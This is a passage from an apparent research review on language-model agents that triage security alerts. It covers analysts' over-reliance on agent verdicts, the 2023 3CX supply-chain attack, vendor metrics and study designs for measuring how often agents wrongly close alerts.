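A majority wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to a human, which agrees with the low escalation threshold in Chowdhury and Tanvir's cost formula. But extra alerts also add to the workload that practitioners blame for over-reliance, so a model that passes on too much could lead analysts to check each verdict less carefully. In a survey cited by Antipov, 1,450 security specialists said that 63% of alerts went unaddressed, though the company that ran the survey, Vectra AI, sells threat-detection tools.

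About half of the participants blamed unreliable output on missing context. One manager's model kept flagging the organisation's backups as possible data theft, because they were large encrypted transfers at night and the model had no information about the backup schedule. A note about the schedule would prevent these false alarms, but an outdated note could hide a real theft. Most participants saw added context as a remedy for hallucination, though one red-team member warned that a good model would still fail if the SOC gave it bad data.

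The study reports participants' perceptions, not measured error rates. The researchers recruited ten of the 25 participants through their industry contacts, and people interested in language models may have been more likely to volunteer. Thurner and colleagues distinguish findings based on experience from expectations, and they class the preference for false positives as an expectation. The conference's reviewers pointed out that the paper labels a finding as experience-based if even one participant had encountered it in practice.

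### The 3CX alerts of March 2023

People made a similar mistake without a language model. In a supply-chain attack, attackers tamper with a product before its supplier delivers it. In March 2023, such an attack affected the desktop app of 3CX, an internet telephony company with more than 600,000 customers.

On 22 March, SentinelOne's security software began detecting suspicious behaviour by the app. SentinelOne (2023) says that its software stopped the altered installers from running and quarantined them. That day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other security products were raising the same alerts. Goodin (2023) reports in Ars Technica that 3CX's support team knew of the detections but took no action for a week, while some users made exceptions to let the app run. On 29 March, SentinelOne published an analysis of a multi-stage attack that ended with information-stealing software.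 Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* (2023) quotes 3CX telling customers on 30 March that the problem appeared to come from a library bundled into its Windows app.

Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) summarizes an interview in which 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the delay to The Register. He said the company had not ignored the alerts but had checked its app on VirusTotal. Because VirusTotal did not flag the app, the company considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive, which he said is not unusual for internet telephony apps. A second check a few days later gave the same result. He said the company understood the extent of the breach only after another security firm, CrowdStrike, supplied the details.

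Each of these reasons had some value as evidence. False alarms about such apps may well be common, which lowers the prior odds of an attack. But the file had been newly altered, so VirusTotal's empty result was weak evidence that it was safe. The second lookup added little because it used the same source. SentinelOne based its detections on what the program did when it ran, and neither lookup explained that behaviour. The company could have looked for an explanation by examining the program's activity or comparing the files with its own source code.

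The app's origin was also misleading. Customers had received the update from 3CX itself, and one altered component still appeared to have a valid digital signature, which normally shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. Trend Micro's *Information on attacks involving 3CX Desktop App* (2023) explains that the attackers exploited an old Windows flaw to keep the signature looking valid. A triage agent that treated a trusted supplier's signature as proof of safety could make the same mistake.

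Elastic, another security company, advised its customers not to create exceptions for the alerts. An exception turns one mistaken verdict into a standing rule, and an agent that later finds the rule may take it as evidence that someone has confirmed the app is safe.

SentinelOne's report promotes the product that caught the attack, and Galea was defending his company's response, so neither source is disinterested. However, the forum post supports SentinelOne's date, and Galea's statement confirms that 3CX dismissed the alert. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. The breach supports his argument only by analogy, because the people involved could have made different mistakes than a model would.

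### Reports from deployed systems

Vendors' reports on their deployed agents tend to describe attacks found and time saved. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter* (2026) covers 120 days of data on an agent that runs in tens of thousands of customer networks. The agent found attack activity that existing alerts had missed, though according to the article, the results come from Microsoft's own environment and data. These figures measure success at finding additional attacks, so they don't show how often an agent wrongly closes an alert.

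*Charting the Future of SOC* (Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar, 2025) describes how Microsoft also uses autonomous agents in a service that monitors customers' systems. All three authors work for Microsoft, so they have a conflict of interest, as does Intezer in its report on infected machines marked as mitigated.

Practitioners can describe deployed systems without trying to sell them. In the study by Thurner and colleagues, a security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees had deployed a language-model application to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which occur when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The paper gives no error rate for the application. The university agent that mistook an image file's name for an attack and the model that flagged nightly backups both produced false warnings, which analysts notice because the alerts reach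 them.

A false closure is harder to document because the SOC learns of it only if it later discovers the attack another way. Even then, the final verdict may not show whether wrong context caused the error. Investigators would need the exact logs and notes the agent received so that they could rerun the alert without the suspect note. If the asset database overwrites old entries, the entry the agent read, which is the most important evidence, would be lost.

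Measuring accuracy by how often analysts agree with an agent can make this problem worse. In Bono's trial, the aware group agreed with about 84% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts. The control group, which did not see them, reached the same conclusion about 63% of the time. The agent's verdicts were the same for both groups, so a vendor measuring agreement would report a figure 21 points higher because the analysts had read the verdicts first. Some of the added agreement was correct, but it also included the extra missed attacks. An independent check would need people who do not know what the agent decided to review a sample of closed alerts.

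### Comparing trials, interviews and single cases

Random assignment lets Bono attribute the difference in misses to the agent's verdicts and sorting rather than to differences between the analysts. But the participants were new to the agent and used it for only about an hour. The gradual loss of checking habits that practitioners described could take months, so the trial may underestimate over-reliance in daily work. The trial could also overestimate over-reliance, since analysts in a real SOC may learn which kinds of verdict their agent gets wrong.

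Interviews can identify possible causes that a short trial would not reveal, such as shared responsibility, but they cannot establish how common those causes are, and people may not know why they accepted a verdict. The 3CX case shows that a false all-clear can outweigh a correct detection when the stakes are high. The case became well known because it went wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often similar all-clears are right.

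Longer studies inside a SOC could observe habits as they form. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes about 14 months of fieldwork at a university SOC with 10 to 20 student analysts at a time. The researchers developed an AI companion and analysed how the analysts used it on live tickets. The right answer to a live ticket may be unknown, so a SOC could add a few test alerts with known causes to its normal queue over several months, if it could safely withdraw them before anyone took disruptive action.

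Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help, while varying the model's explanations, citations and stated confidence. To test over-trust in context, such a study would also need to vary the enrichment. One group could receive the logs and a stale vendor note, and another could also receive a model's verdict based on the note. If both groups closed the alert equally often, the note itself would be misleading the analysts. If the second group closed it more often, the verdict would be adding to the harm.
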